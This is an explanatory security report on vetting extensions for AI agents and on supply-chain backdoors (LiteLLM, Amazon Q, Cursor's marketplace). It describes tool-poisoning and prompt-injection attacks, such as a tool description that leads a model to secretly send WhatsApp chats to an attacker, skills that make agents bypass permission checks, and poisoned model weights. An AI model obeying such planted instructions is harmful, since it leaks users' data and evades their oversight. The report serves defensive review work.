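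8. Realistic load and hostile input. The team tests with as many simultaneous users as it expects, on data that resembles the real data. It includes slow and complicated requests, because a few of these can exhaust a server as effectively as a flood of simple ones. Hostile tests include malformed values, file paths outside the permitted folder, and records containing instructions addressed to the model. The team repeats these last tests, since a model may ignore an instruction once and follow it the next time. Approval stops if the extension runs an attacker's command or returns another user's data.

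9. Decision, conditions and expiry date. The reviewer approves the extension, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. An approval names the version and its hash, the permitted data and access, the person who checks each condition, and the date on which permission ends. A new version, a new maintainer or a request for more access should trigger an earlier review.

Few companies can do all this work for every small extension. A tool that only formats dates and cannot access files or the network may need just the first four steps and the last. A company without time to fully assess every extension that handles private data or changes records should approve fewer of them.

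### Scorecard and the OSPS Baseline

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, publishes two aids for the early steps. The first, Scorecard, is a free program that runs about 20 automated checks on a project's code repository, such as whether the project has a security policy, pins its dependencies and reviews code changes. It scores each check from 0 to 10.

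Scorecard combines these into an average in which checks for greater risks count for more. The weights are 10 for critical risks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. Maintenance counts as high risk, while pinned dependencies and a security policy count as medium. If a project scored 10 for maintenance and 0 for the other two, its average across those three checks would be:

(10 × 7.5 + 0 × 5 + 0 × 5) ÷ (7.5 + 5 + 5) = 4.3

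A reviewer should look at the individual scores, because very different projects can have the same average. The maintenance check mainly measures recent activity, so a project that one person updates every week can get full marks, while a small, finished library that needs no changes may score badly.

The second aid, the Open Source Project Security (OSPS) Baseline, is a list of requirements at three levels. Level 1 applies to every project, Level 2 to projects with at least two maintainers and a small number of regular users, and Level 3 to projects with many regular users. At Level 1, for example, people need multi-factor authentication to change sensitive repository settings. Level 3 requires someone other than the author to approve each change to the main code. Software can check some requirements, but for others the reviewer has to rely on the project's own statements or look for evidence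 by hand.

Both aids describe how a project works more than what its extension does. Neither shows whether a connector requests too much access, what instructions its tool descriptions contain for a model, whether a remote server runs the code in the public repository, or how the extension performs under a particular customer's load. Reviewers can use them for much of steps 2 and 3 and part of step 4, but the later steps need hands-on testing.

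### An example: a database connector

Suppose a company wants its AI assistant to answer support staff's questions about orders. An employee finds an open-source MCP server that connects assistants to the company's type of database. The server has 6,400 stars, one maintainer, unpinned dependencies, and no authentication. The company wants 30 people to use it.

| Step | What the reviewers find | Result |
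|---|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | The support manager will own it. Staff only need to look up orders. | Pass |
| Maintenance | The latest release is three weeks old, but only one person can publish a fix. | Needs a backup |
| Security response | There is no private contact. The maintainer fixed the one reported flaw in nine days. | Needs monitoring |
| Code and dependencies | Nothing in the code looks out of place, but each installation may download different package versions. | Needs pinning |
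| Authentication and secrets | Anyone on the office network can query the database through the connector. | Stop |
| Logging | The log names the tool but not the user or the query. | Needs better logs |
| Failure and rollback | The connector stops if the database is unavailable, and someone has to restart it. The previous version reinstalls without trouble. | Acceptable for lookups |
| Load and hostile input | Thirty simultaneous queries slow the order system. In 2 of 20 runs, a sentence hidden in an order note leads the assistant to send a delete command, which the connector carries out. | Stop |

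The reviewers refuse the connector as published, but they approve a 90-day pilot under these conditions:

- The company installs its own copy of the reviewed version, with every dependency pinned to an exact version and hash.
- A second engineer learns the code well enough to fix it, and checks the project for reported flaws every week.
- Staff reach the connector only through a gateway that requires a company sign-in and logs each user's queries.
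- The connector works on a separate copy of the order data, using a read-only account that cannot see payment details or home addresses.
- The gateway limits how long queries can run and how many can run at once.

The reviewers repeat the failed tests with these controls in place before any staff get access. The read-only account prevents deletion even if the model follows malicious instructions in a note. Such instructions could still lead the assistant to reveal order data, so the account has no access to the most sensitive fields. If the company has no engineer who can maintain its copy of the connector, it should refuse the connector.

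Commercial connectors need this assessment too. TrendAI found 77 security issues in seven MCP servers from one commercial vendor of database connectors. It found that several of the servers were open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets someone's input run as a database command.

### Questionnaires, audits and certificates

Customers often cannot inspect the code of a remote server or of the host product itself, so they have to rely on evidence about the company behind it. One common source is a standard questionnaire for AI vendors, such as the AI-CAIQ. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes the AI-CAIQ, and the questions follow its list of recommended AI security controls. A standard form makes vendors easier to compare and puts their claims in writing.

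Security questionnaires are limited because vendors answer them themselves and describe the company more than any particular extension. A customer can learn more by asking for proof of the few most important answers. If the product has a marketplace, the customer should ask who can replace files in the marketplace, how the vendor would notice a replacement, and how quickly the vendor could remove an extension from customers' computers.

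An outside firm checks some of these claims in an audit. Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* confirm that the audit plan covers third-party dependencies in proportion to their risk. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* recommends that customers have their own AI operations, including third-party services, independently assessed at least once a year. Neither kind of audit involves reading the code of every extension.

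AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures agents. It combines a yearly audit with technical tests at least every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance lists adversarial testing, access controls and safeguards against prompt injection among the security measures AIUC-1 covers. On June 30, 2026, the Alliance added AIUC-1 to its STAR Registry, a public list of vendors' security assessments (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

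Cursor announced its AIUC-1 certification on August 13, 2026. Moras reports in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that the audit firm Schellman reviewed Cursor's documented controls and how it applied them. Evaluators also ran several thousand test scenarios on Cursor's code editor and cloud agents, in a typical business configuration, to see whether the agents would write vulnerable code, run unsafe commands or delete data. Cursor passed these tests. The announcement mentions MCP security among the requirements for coding agents but does not mention Cursor's extension marketplace. It refers readers to a separate report for the certificate's full scope.

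Eleven weeks later, an attacker used a stolen credential to place a malicious extension on the cache that serves Cursor's marketplace, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The breach does not show that the tests Cursor described were wrong, because they concerned the behaviour of its agents, and an agent could pass all of them while someone replaced files on a marketplace server. The audit of Cursor's controls is more relevant, but the announcement does not establish whether it covered the marketplace or its credentials. Customers therefore had no good reason to treat the certificate as evidence that the marketplace was safe.

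Cursor had other credentials besides AIUC-1. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that by August 27 Cursor's security page also listed SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover a company's general security, so they are more relevant to a stolen credential than tests of an agent's behaviour are. Here too, customers would need to know which systems the auditors examined.

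A supplier's certificate may also reveal little about how the supplier vets extensions. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to check suppliers, but that requirement concerns companies that provide AI models, not publishers of plug-ins. AIUC updates the AIUC-1 standard every quarter, so a customer should check which version the auditors used.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify. The vendor also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they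 certified unsafe agents. This gives AIUC a real incentive to be careful, but the incentive is strongest for losses that the insurance covers, which may not include a customer's losses from a malicious extension.

Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. For a product with third-party extensions, buyers should also ask whether the audit included the marketplace, the servers that deliver its files and the credentials that allow changes to those files.

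## How backdoors enter through extension code

### What counts as a backdoor

The attacker who replaced files in Cursor's marketplace was trying to install a backdoor on developers' computers. A backdoor is deliberate, hidden from the people who run the software, and gives the person who added it continuing access or control. Code that only wipes a disk is malicious, but it isn't a backdoor because it doesn't give the attacker continuing access or control.

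An attacker can keep access even if the code runs only once. The altered plug-in in Red Hat's example sent out the contents of a credentials file. The attacker could keep using those credentials until someone replaced them, so the plug-in contained a backdoor.

Undisclosed telemetry, which is usage data that a program sends to its publisher without telling the user, is harder to classify. It is deliberate and hidden, as a backdoor is, but a count of button clicks gives the publisher no access to anyone's account or computer. It is a privacy problem and may break the law. It becomes a backdoor if the data includes working credentials or if the program will carry out commands from the publisher's server. Reviewers should therefore check what the program does with the server's replies as well as what it sends.

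Suppose a developer creates an account with a fixed password to test a server, then forgets to remove it before release. The account gives continuing access, but it is a vulnerability because the developer wasn't hiding anything. If the developer had left it there to use later, it would be a backdoor, and the code might look exactly the same. Reviewers should block the extension in either case. When they later decide whether to trust the publisher again, they can look for signs of concealment, such as misleading names, scrambled code, or code in the published package that is missing from the public source.

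A remote-update function gives the publisher the most power, since it can download and run new code at any time. If the publisher hides the function, it is a backdoor even if nobody has misused it yet. A documented updater is an ordinary feature, but it still deserves a close look because anyone who steals the publisher's credentials may be able to use it too.

### Hostile publishers and misleading names

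A developer writes an extension, names it, builds a package from the source code and uploads the package to a marketplace, which delivers copies to users. An attacker can introduce a backdoor at any of these steps.

The simplest way to introduce a backdoor is to write a malicious extension and publish it. In February 2026, Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for AI agents, and found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious. According to Security Signal's *Your AI Agent's Plugins Could Be Malware. Nobody's Checking*, the malicious skills came from several campaigns by different attackers.

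Someone who picked ten of those skills at random would have had about a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. People don't choose at random, so the real risk depended on which skills they installed. The figure also applies to only one marketplace at one time. The share of malicious skills there was more than twice the 5.2% of skills in which Liu and colleagues found strong signs of malicious intent, but the two teams looked at different collections and used different methods.

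To guard against a hostile publisher, reviewers need to examine what an extension does before approving it. Confirming who published it doesn't help much, because the attacker is the publisher. Reviewers can compare the extension with its stated purpose, run it in a sandbox, and look at what else the publisher has released. A publisher may still turn hostile after approval.

Attackers can also give a malicious package a name that people mistake for a trusted one. Security Signal gives the example of crossenv, an npm package that developers installed when they wanted cross-env. It sent out their environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys. Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of the invented names.

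Names can also collide without a spelling mistake. A company might have an internal package called billing-tools, and an attacker might publish a package with the same name on a public registry. If the company's package manager searches both places, it may install the attacker's. Similarly, a publisher that owns a name on one editor marketplace may not own it on another.

Customers can avoid most of these mistakes by copying the full identifier from the publisher's website and recording which marketplace it belongs to. Companies should reserve their internal names or configure package managers to fetch those packages only from the internal registry. An approved list also helps if it identifies both the extension and its publisher.

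### Hijacked publishing credentials: LiteLLM

A new extension from an unknown publisher may attract few users. An attacker can reach many more by taking over a popular one. This requires the publisher's password or an upload token, a secret that lets a program publish new versions without a person signing in.

LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI.

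Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how they believe this happened. LiteLLM's automated build process used Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised. Because LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, the build process ran a compromised one. Every build step shared one environment, which held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials, so the scanner could read them even though it didn't need them.

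The attacker then bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The maintainers initially suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's account. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to an upload token exposed through Trivy, which agrees with Dholakia and Jaff's later explanation.

The malicious code in litellm version 1.82.7 searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and keys for logging in to other computers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to the attacker. Schaumann (2026) reported in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* that the code also installed a backdoor.

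LiteLLM version 1.82.8 was more dangerous than 1.82.7. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in a file belonging to LiteLLM's proxy server and would run when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the code could run even in programs that had nothing to do with LiteLLM. Security Signal argues that malicious skills are worse than malicious packages because agents use a skill repeatedly, while a package attacks once, during installation. Version 1.82.8 is a counterexample to the claim about packages, since its code could run every time Python started.

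Accounts differ on how long people could download the malicious versions. LiteLLM's maintainers put it at about 40 minutes. lilMONSTER, a blog for small businesses, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes in an article about PyPI's report, and counts more than 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM and a second compromised package, Telnyx. The longer figure is plausible because FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, added version 1.82.7 to its warning almost two hours after the first upload (*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, 2026). LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload, and customers should use that longer window.

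Some victims had never chosen LiteLLM themselves, but their agent frameworks or MCP servers depended on it without specifying a version, so the package manager downloaded the newest one. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software with its dependencies, were safe because the image fixed their versions. People who installed from the source code on GitHub were also safe because the attacker had not changed it.

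Publishers can reduce this risk by requiring multi-factor authentication for their accounts, but a stolen upload token may work without it. They should also keep publishing credentials away from tests and scanners, and pin the versions of the tools that run during a build. Dholakia and Jaff report that LiteLLM has started doing both. It also plans to wait before adopting new versions of its dependencies, so that others have time to find problems.

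Customers can compare a published package with its source code. After the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers did this for 20 earlier PyPI releases and found that all matched. The same comparison would have revealed extra code in the two malicious versions, but few customers do this check before every update.

### Compromised builds: Amazon Q

A build turns source code into the package that users install. An attacker who controls the build can add code to the package and leave the source clean. This happened in 2020 to SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. The attackers' malware swapped one source file during the build, and SolarWinds then signed and distributed an update containing a backdoor.

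In July 2025 an attacker used a weakness in a build system to reach the source code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The assistant's extension for the code editor VS Code had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes an attack that used a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration. The token had more access than it should have had, and the attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. The release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had prevented it from running. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

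An outsider could obtain such a token from some projects by proposing a change to their code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and some projects automatically build each proposal to test it. On CodeBuild, AWS's build service, code in a proposal could read the repository's access token from the computer's memory during the build, according to an AWS bulletin (2025). The Amazon Q attacker exploited an issue of this kind, according to *CodeBreach*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz. AWS has since added a setting that requires someone to approve a build before an outsider's code runs.

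TechRadar describes the malicious code, which included a prompt, as designed to wipe data. By that description it was not a backdoor, but the attacker could have added one the same way. AWS's controls did not stop the release from reaching customers, but the syntax error protected them.

The best check here is to require a second person's approval for every change, as Red Hat recommends. The attacker's token should not be able to bypass that approval, and build tokens should have only the access they need. Reviewing changes will not help if the source is clean and the build itself is under attack. In that case, a second team can build the same source on a separate system and compare the results, although this works only if the project's builds produce identical files each time.

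### A tampered marketplace: Cursor

An attacker can also replace the file that users download, without attacking the publisher. This happened at Cursor on October 29, 2026.

Cursor's code editor is based on VS Code and can use many of the same extensions. Cursor gets these from Open VSX, an independent registry, and delivers them through a cache that stores copies to speed up downloads. The attack did not affect the Cursor Marketplace, which is a separate service for plug-ins.

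Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, gives the following sequence:

1. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for others. The key could read one storage area that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker obtained it.
2. The storage area contained traces, which are records of what coding agents did during users' sessions. Most were from 2025. The users had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use the traces to train models. A small number contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
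3. The attacker used those credentials to reach some of the online services that Cursor's staff used. There they found archived source code, customer support messages and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. On October 29 the attacker used a stolen credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly on the marketplace cache.
5. Cursor removed the altered copies after about eleven hours and took the whole extension marketplace offline. It replaced its credentials, checked the other extensions and rebuilt the marketplace. It last saw activity from the attacker on November 1, and blocked it.

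Cursor had given Fireworks read-only access to old data, which probably looked like a limited risk. But traces in that data contained API credentials from fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, which were enough to give the attacker a way into other systems. At most 5,000 users could have received an altered copy.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered one breach on October 6. On October 24, attackers reached its development machines through a cloud provider. Cursor blames Fireworks for the exposed key but doesn't say which breach was responsible.

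The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes an altered extension that kept its real name, identifier and original code. A researcher quoted in the article found 66 malicious lines in front of the original code. These lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without the user opening Claude Code or clicking on anything.

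The code collected information such as the computer's name, the username, the user's Git email address and the public IP address. It also collected the names of up to 40 environment variables that seemed to hold credentials. It did not send their values, but a variable's name can reveal which cloud provider a company uses.

It then tried to set up remote login through SSH, a standard way to control one computer from another. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the user's account and tried to turn on the computer's SSH service. It also tried to open an outgoing connection that the attacker could use to reach the computer, and background scripts retried this connection about once a minute. According to Cursor's *Security notice* from October 29, these scripts could keep running after the user uninstalled the extension.

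Remote login failed on most computers because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which editor extensions don't normally have. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, also found mistakes in the attacker's Mac and Windows code. On a Mac, the code first checked whether remote login was off, but for a standard user, macOS returns an error message instead of the setting. The code did not find the word "Off" in the message, so it never tried to turn remote login on. The Windows version sent its setup command to a program that Windows computers don't normally have.

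Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in where the SSH service failed to start. But Hall notes that some users already had remote login turned on. The attacker's key would have worked on those computers while the attacker's server was running. Cursor and the server's hosting company have since taken the server offline. Cursor still advised affected users to remove the key and scripts and to replace any credentials the attacker could have reached.

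Some early reports suggested that Anthropic itself had been compromised. Hall, writing for the security company Phorion, described a compromise of the official extension. The Hacker News article opened similarly but later traced the problem to Cursor's marketplace. Open VSX never had the malicious code. Rojas reports that Microsoft found no malicious copies in its VS Code marketplace or in the npm package, and that Anthropic told Microsoft its own systems had not been compromised.

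Because the attacker had changed only Cursor's cache, customers could safely use a copy of the extension from another official source. If the attacker had taken over Anthropic's release process, customers would have had to distrust copies from every marketplace, and perhaps the next version too.

### Hashes and signatures

A customer can detect a replaced file by comparing its hash with the hash of a clean copy. With SHA-256, a common hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a malicious file that has the same hash as a given clean one.

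Customers who check a download against an expected hash should get that hash from somewhere other than the download server, such as the publisher's website or a record they made during vetting. An attacker who controls the server can replace both the file and the hash next to it. A match shows only that the file is identical to the one that was hashed, so a malicious release will also pass if the customer recorded its hash after the attack.

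Hashes are also stricter than version numbers. On PyPI, one version can consist of several files, and publishers can add files after the release. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old version that many customers had pinned by number. PyPI's Seth Larson announced in July 2026 that the registry now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (quoted in Willison, 2026). He knew of no attack that had added files to old releases this way. Pinning the hash also protects customers during the first 14 days.

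Allowing only known good hashes is safer than blocking known bad ones. Cursor's first notice gave hashes for two altered files. The updated Japanese version, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, lists four files across versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, and only one of their hashes appeared in the first notice. A company that searched only for the first two hashes would have missed the other three files.

A digital signature connects a file to whoever holds a particular key. The publisher keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a release, the publisher hashes it and signs the hash with the private key. The host product uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that exact file. Unlike a recorded hash, the public key also works for new versions, so customers do not need a new expected value for every release.

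A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show what the file does. Signing also fails to protect users if an attacker steals the private key or if the host product accepts unsigned files.

Customers must also get the right public key. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images with Cosign and recommends taking the public key from one fixed commit in its repository, because nobody can change a commit's contents without changing its identifier. Customers can also find the key through a release label, but then they depend on the repository's rules to stop anyone from moving the label.

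### Trusted publishing and build provenance

Trusted publishing replaces a stored upload token with proof that an approved build is running. On PyPI it works as follows:

1. The publisher tells the registry which repository and which automated workflow may release the package.
2. When that workflow runs, the build platform gives it a signed statement identifying the repository and workflow.
3. The registry checks the statement and returns an upload token that expires within minutes.
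4. The workflow uses the token to publish the package.

With trusted publishing, the publisher no longer has a long-lived token that someone can steal and use weeks later. LiteLLM's maintainers began moving to it after the attack. Akamai reports that Telnyx also adopted it after the same campaign compromised its package.

Trusted publishing controls who can upload a package, and build provenance lets customers check afterwards how it was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation that sets levels for build provenance. At Build Level 1, the publisher provides a record of how it built the package. At Level 2, a hosted build platform creates and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing key out of reach of the code that runs during a build.

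The provenance record includes the package's hash, the source repository, usually the exact commit, and the platform that ran the build. The customer first checks the platform's signature and confirms that the hash matches the downloaded file, then compares the repository and build process with the expected ones. This last comparison is essential because an attacker can produce valid provenance for a malicious package built from their own repository.

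### Which checks would have exposed each attack

The altered Claude Code extension had the same name and version number as a real release, so a customer who pinned only the version number could still have received it. Checking it against a hash from Open VSX or Anthropic would have exposed the change, but a hash from Cursor's cache might not have, because the attacker could write to the cache.

A signature from Anthropic would also have exposed the substitution if the editor had required and checked one, since the attacker did not have Anthropic's signing key. Cursor could have used its own signature, as long as the cache credentials did not also give access to the signing key. In describing the attack, Cursor does not say whether its editor checked hashes or signatures. Either the editor had no effective check, or the attacker bypassed it.

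SLSA provenance would have worked similarly, because the altered file's hash would not have matched any record from Anthropic's build. Trusted publishing would have made no difference, because it protects uploads to a registry and this attacker never uploaded anything to Open VSX.

The table shows how the same measures apply to the other attacks, assuming the customer or host product runs the check and rejects files that fail.

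| Attack | Hash of a known clean copy | Publisher's signature | Trusted publishing | SLSA build provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's cache | Exposes it, if the hash comes from outside the cache | Exposes it | No effect | Exposes it |
| LiteLLM | No clean copy of the new versions exists | Exposes it, if the attacker cannot reach the signing key | Removes the stored token | Exposes the direct upload |
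| Amazon Q | No clean copy of the new version exists | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| ClawHub | No clean copy exists | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Look-alike name | Exposes it, if the customer has the intended package's hash | Exposes it, if the customer expects a certain publisher | Misses it | Exposes it, if the customer expects a certain repository |

The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that checking hashes alone would not have protected LiteLLM customers, because PyPI had a valid hash for each malicious file. Pinning version 1.82.6 would have protected them because the package manager would not have downloaded anything newer. The handbook also recommends waiting seven days before accepting new releases, which would have avoided both malicious versions.

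Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions. Waiting helps only if someone finds the problem in time. TechRadar dates the malicious Amazon Q commit to July 13, and AWS published its bulletin on July 23, so a seven-day wait might have been too short. In Cursor's case, the attacker replaced copies of existing versions, so a rule based on the release date could have let the malicious copies through.

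Trusted publishing might not have prevented the unauthorised LiteLLM upload, contrary to the handbook's claim. It would have removed the token that the attacker stole, but LiteLLM ran its scanner in the same environment as its release process. With that arrangement, a compromised scanner might still have been able to request a short-lived token or alter the package before the upload. LiteLLM also needed to separate the scanner from the release process, which its maintainers are now doing.

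Valid provenance also doesn't prove that a package is safe. LiteLLM's attacker uploaded the malicious packages directly, so those packages would not have had valid provenance from the official build. If the compromised scanner had instead changed the package during an official build, the build platform could have produced a genuine provenance record for a malicious file. SLSA Level 3 isolates builds from one another but does not ensure that every tool inside a build is trustworthy.

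The Amazon Q release would have passed all four checks because the malicious code was in the official repository, and AWS built it through the official process and released it. Provenance could later have helped investigators identify the commit behind version 1.84.0. But to stop the release, someone would have had to read the change and question why a coding assistant needed to delete data.

A malicious publisher on ClawHub could also have passed every check without stealing anything, by signing the skill with a real key, publishing it through an approved workflow and supplying accurate provenance. Once someone had identified the skill as malicious, this evidence would have made it easier to find and remove the publisher's other skills. Until then, customers would have known from a valid signature only that the skill had not been altered since the publisher signed it.

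## Backdoors in written instructions and model files

An attacker can put a backdoor in a tool's description or a skill's instructions, because AI agents act on text as well as code. Someone who reviews only the code may find nothing wrong. An attacker can also train a model to misbehave, which puts the backdoor in the model's weights.

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), an early warning about tool poisoning from the security company Invariant Labs, gives a simple example. The tool's code adds two numbers and returns the sum. It also accepts a piece of text labelled "sidenote" but does nothing with it. In the tool's description, the attacker tells the model to read the user's private login key and put it in the side note. The host product then sends the key to the attacker's server as an ordinary input. When Invariant Labs tried this on Cursor, the editor asked the user to approve the call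 but did not show the key.

Asking for approval when the model calls a tool can also be too late, because the model has already read the tool's description. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) compares this to a burglar alarm that turns on after the burglar is inside.

### How one server exposed another's messages

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration with two MCP servers connected to the same assistant. One was an honest server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a random fact of the day. The attack went as follows:

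1. The user installed the fact-of-the-day server and approved its tool, which had a harmless description.
2. The next time the server started, it returned a different description. The host product did not tell the user.
3. The host product gave the model the descriptions from both servers. In the new one, the researchers had written false rules for using WhatsApp. The model was to send every message to a certain phone number, supposedly a relay, and attach the user's recent chats. It was also to keep this from the user.
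4. The user asked the assistant to send a message. The model called the honest WhatsApp tool, but with the attacker's number and the chat history.
5. The host product asked the user to approve the call. The window showed an unfamiliar number and what looked like a short greeting. The chat history was on the same line, so far to the right that the user would have had to scroll to see it.
6. The user approved, and the honest server sent the chat history to the attacker.

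The assistant never called the fact-of-the-day tool, and the two servers never contacted each other. A sandbox around the attacker's server would not have stopped the attack, because the server only had to supply text. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, since the message came from the user's own account.

The host product was wrong to assume the description was honest and to let one server's text control how the model used another server's tool. It also treated the user's approval of the old description as approval of the new one, and relied on the user to notice the theft in a window that hid most of the message. The NSA, which cites this demonstration, recommends putting agents, plug-ins and models in separate trust zones, each with its own controls.

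Many host products still had similar weaknesses a year later. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them against four kinds of tool poisoning. Five did not check tool descriptions for suspicious instructions before passing them to the model, and the MCP specification does not require this check. Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline displayed all the inputs in their approval windows, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. Six of the seven products used the same model, so differences in their results came mainly from the products.

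Customers can't count on the model to refuse, either. Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, which tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time. That model is now old, and newer ones may do better.

### The 157 malicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for the same kind of attack in skills. Some of these researchers had worked on *Agent Skills in the Wild*, which could flag suspicious patterns but not confirm malice. This time they also ran the suspicious skills:

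1. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two marketplaces.
2. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 patterns, such as code that collects access keys. They also had a language model, GPT-5.2, look for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
3. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its network connections, file access and requests to the operating system. They tried several inputs, with a limit of 60 seconds. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious.
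4. Two researchers separately examined those 762 skills and compared what each one did with its description. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered this at least probable.

Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, about one in 630 of those collected. That share is much lower than the 11.9% that Koi Security found on ClawHub, but the marketplaces were different and this test was stricter. The study used six categories of malicious behaviour, and the examples come from it.

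| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | Collecting passwords or keys without permission | A workflow skill sends access keys to a supposed analytics service |
| Data exfiltration | Sending private data to an outside address | An email skill secretly copies messages to the attacker |
| Remote execution | Downloading and running outside code | Skills that imitate known brands install a program from the attacker's server |
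| Privilege abuse | Taking more access than the stated purpose needs | A planning skill turns off the agent's permission checks |
| Agent manipulation | Instructing the agent to bypass safety controls | A Slack skill forbids the agent to ask the user questions |
| Hidden functionality | Doing things that the description does not reveal | A presentation skill uploads the user's files as a "backup" |

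Most of the attackers wanted data. The researchers found 110 skills that used remote execution without trying to override the agent's instructions, 16 that tried to override the instructions without using remote execution, and eight that did both.

The researchers labelled 632 harmful features in the 157 skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in scripts. SKILL.md can contain ordinary commands, such as one that downloads and runs a program, as well as attempts to manipulate the agent. Only about a third of the features belonged to the instruction-based types. Reviewers should therefore check SKILL.md for dangerous commands as well as manipulative language.

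If a skill is a copy, they should also compare it with the original. The presentation skill was nearly identical to a legitimate one, but the attacker had added three lines to a file of almost 500. Comparing a skill's behaviour with its description is also useful, since 115 of the 157 had features that a user could not have guessed from the description.

One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, so averages across the whole set mostly reflect that publisher's methods. The study also covered only two marketplaces at a single point in time. A later count in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills.

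The greatest uncertainty is how many skills wait before doing harm. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated within 60 seconds. If the same share of all the unconfirmed candidates had such triggers, and every skill with one was malicious, the total would rise from 157 to about 4,000. However, nobody saw these skills do any harm. Most of the 605 candidates that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious were harmless tools such as credential managers. The real total is unknown, and 157 is best treated as a minimum. The marketplaces removed all 157 confirmed skills after the researchers reported them.

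### Model files that run code

A model file can carry a backdoor as malicious code or through "model poisoning", in which an attacker trains the weights to misbehave under certain conditions (Microsoft, 2026). Malware scanners are a first defence against malicious code, but they do not check for behaviour that a model has learned.

The code problem comes mostly from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. A program that opens the file carries out these instructions, some of which call Python functions by name. Honest publishers use these calls to rebuild the model, but an attacker can use them to run commands on the user's computer.

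Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file stores the weights as plain values. The program that opens it reads those values without calling functions chosen by the publisher, so an attacker has no place to put a command.

The safetensors format removes the risk that opening a model file will run malicious code, but it doesn't protect against a model that was trained to do harm. If an attacker trains a model to steal passwords after a certain date and saves it as a safetensors file, the file will open safely and the model will still steal passwords.

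| Format | Can it carry an attacker's code? | Can it carry poisoned weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including many PyTorch and joblib files | Yes | Yes |
| TorchScript and HDF5 | Yes | Yes |
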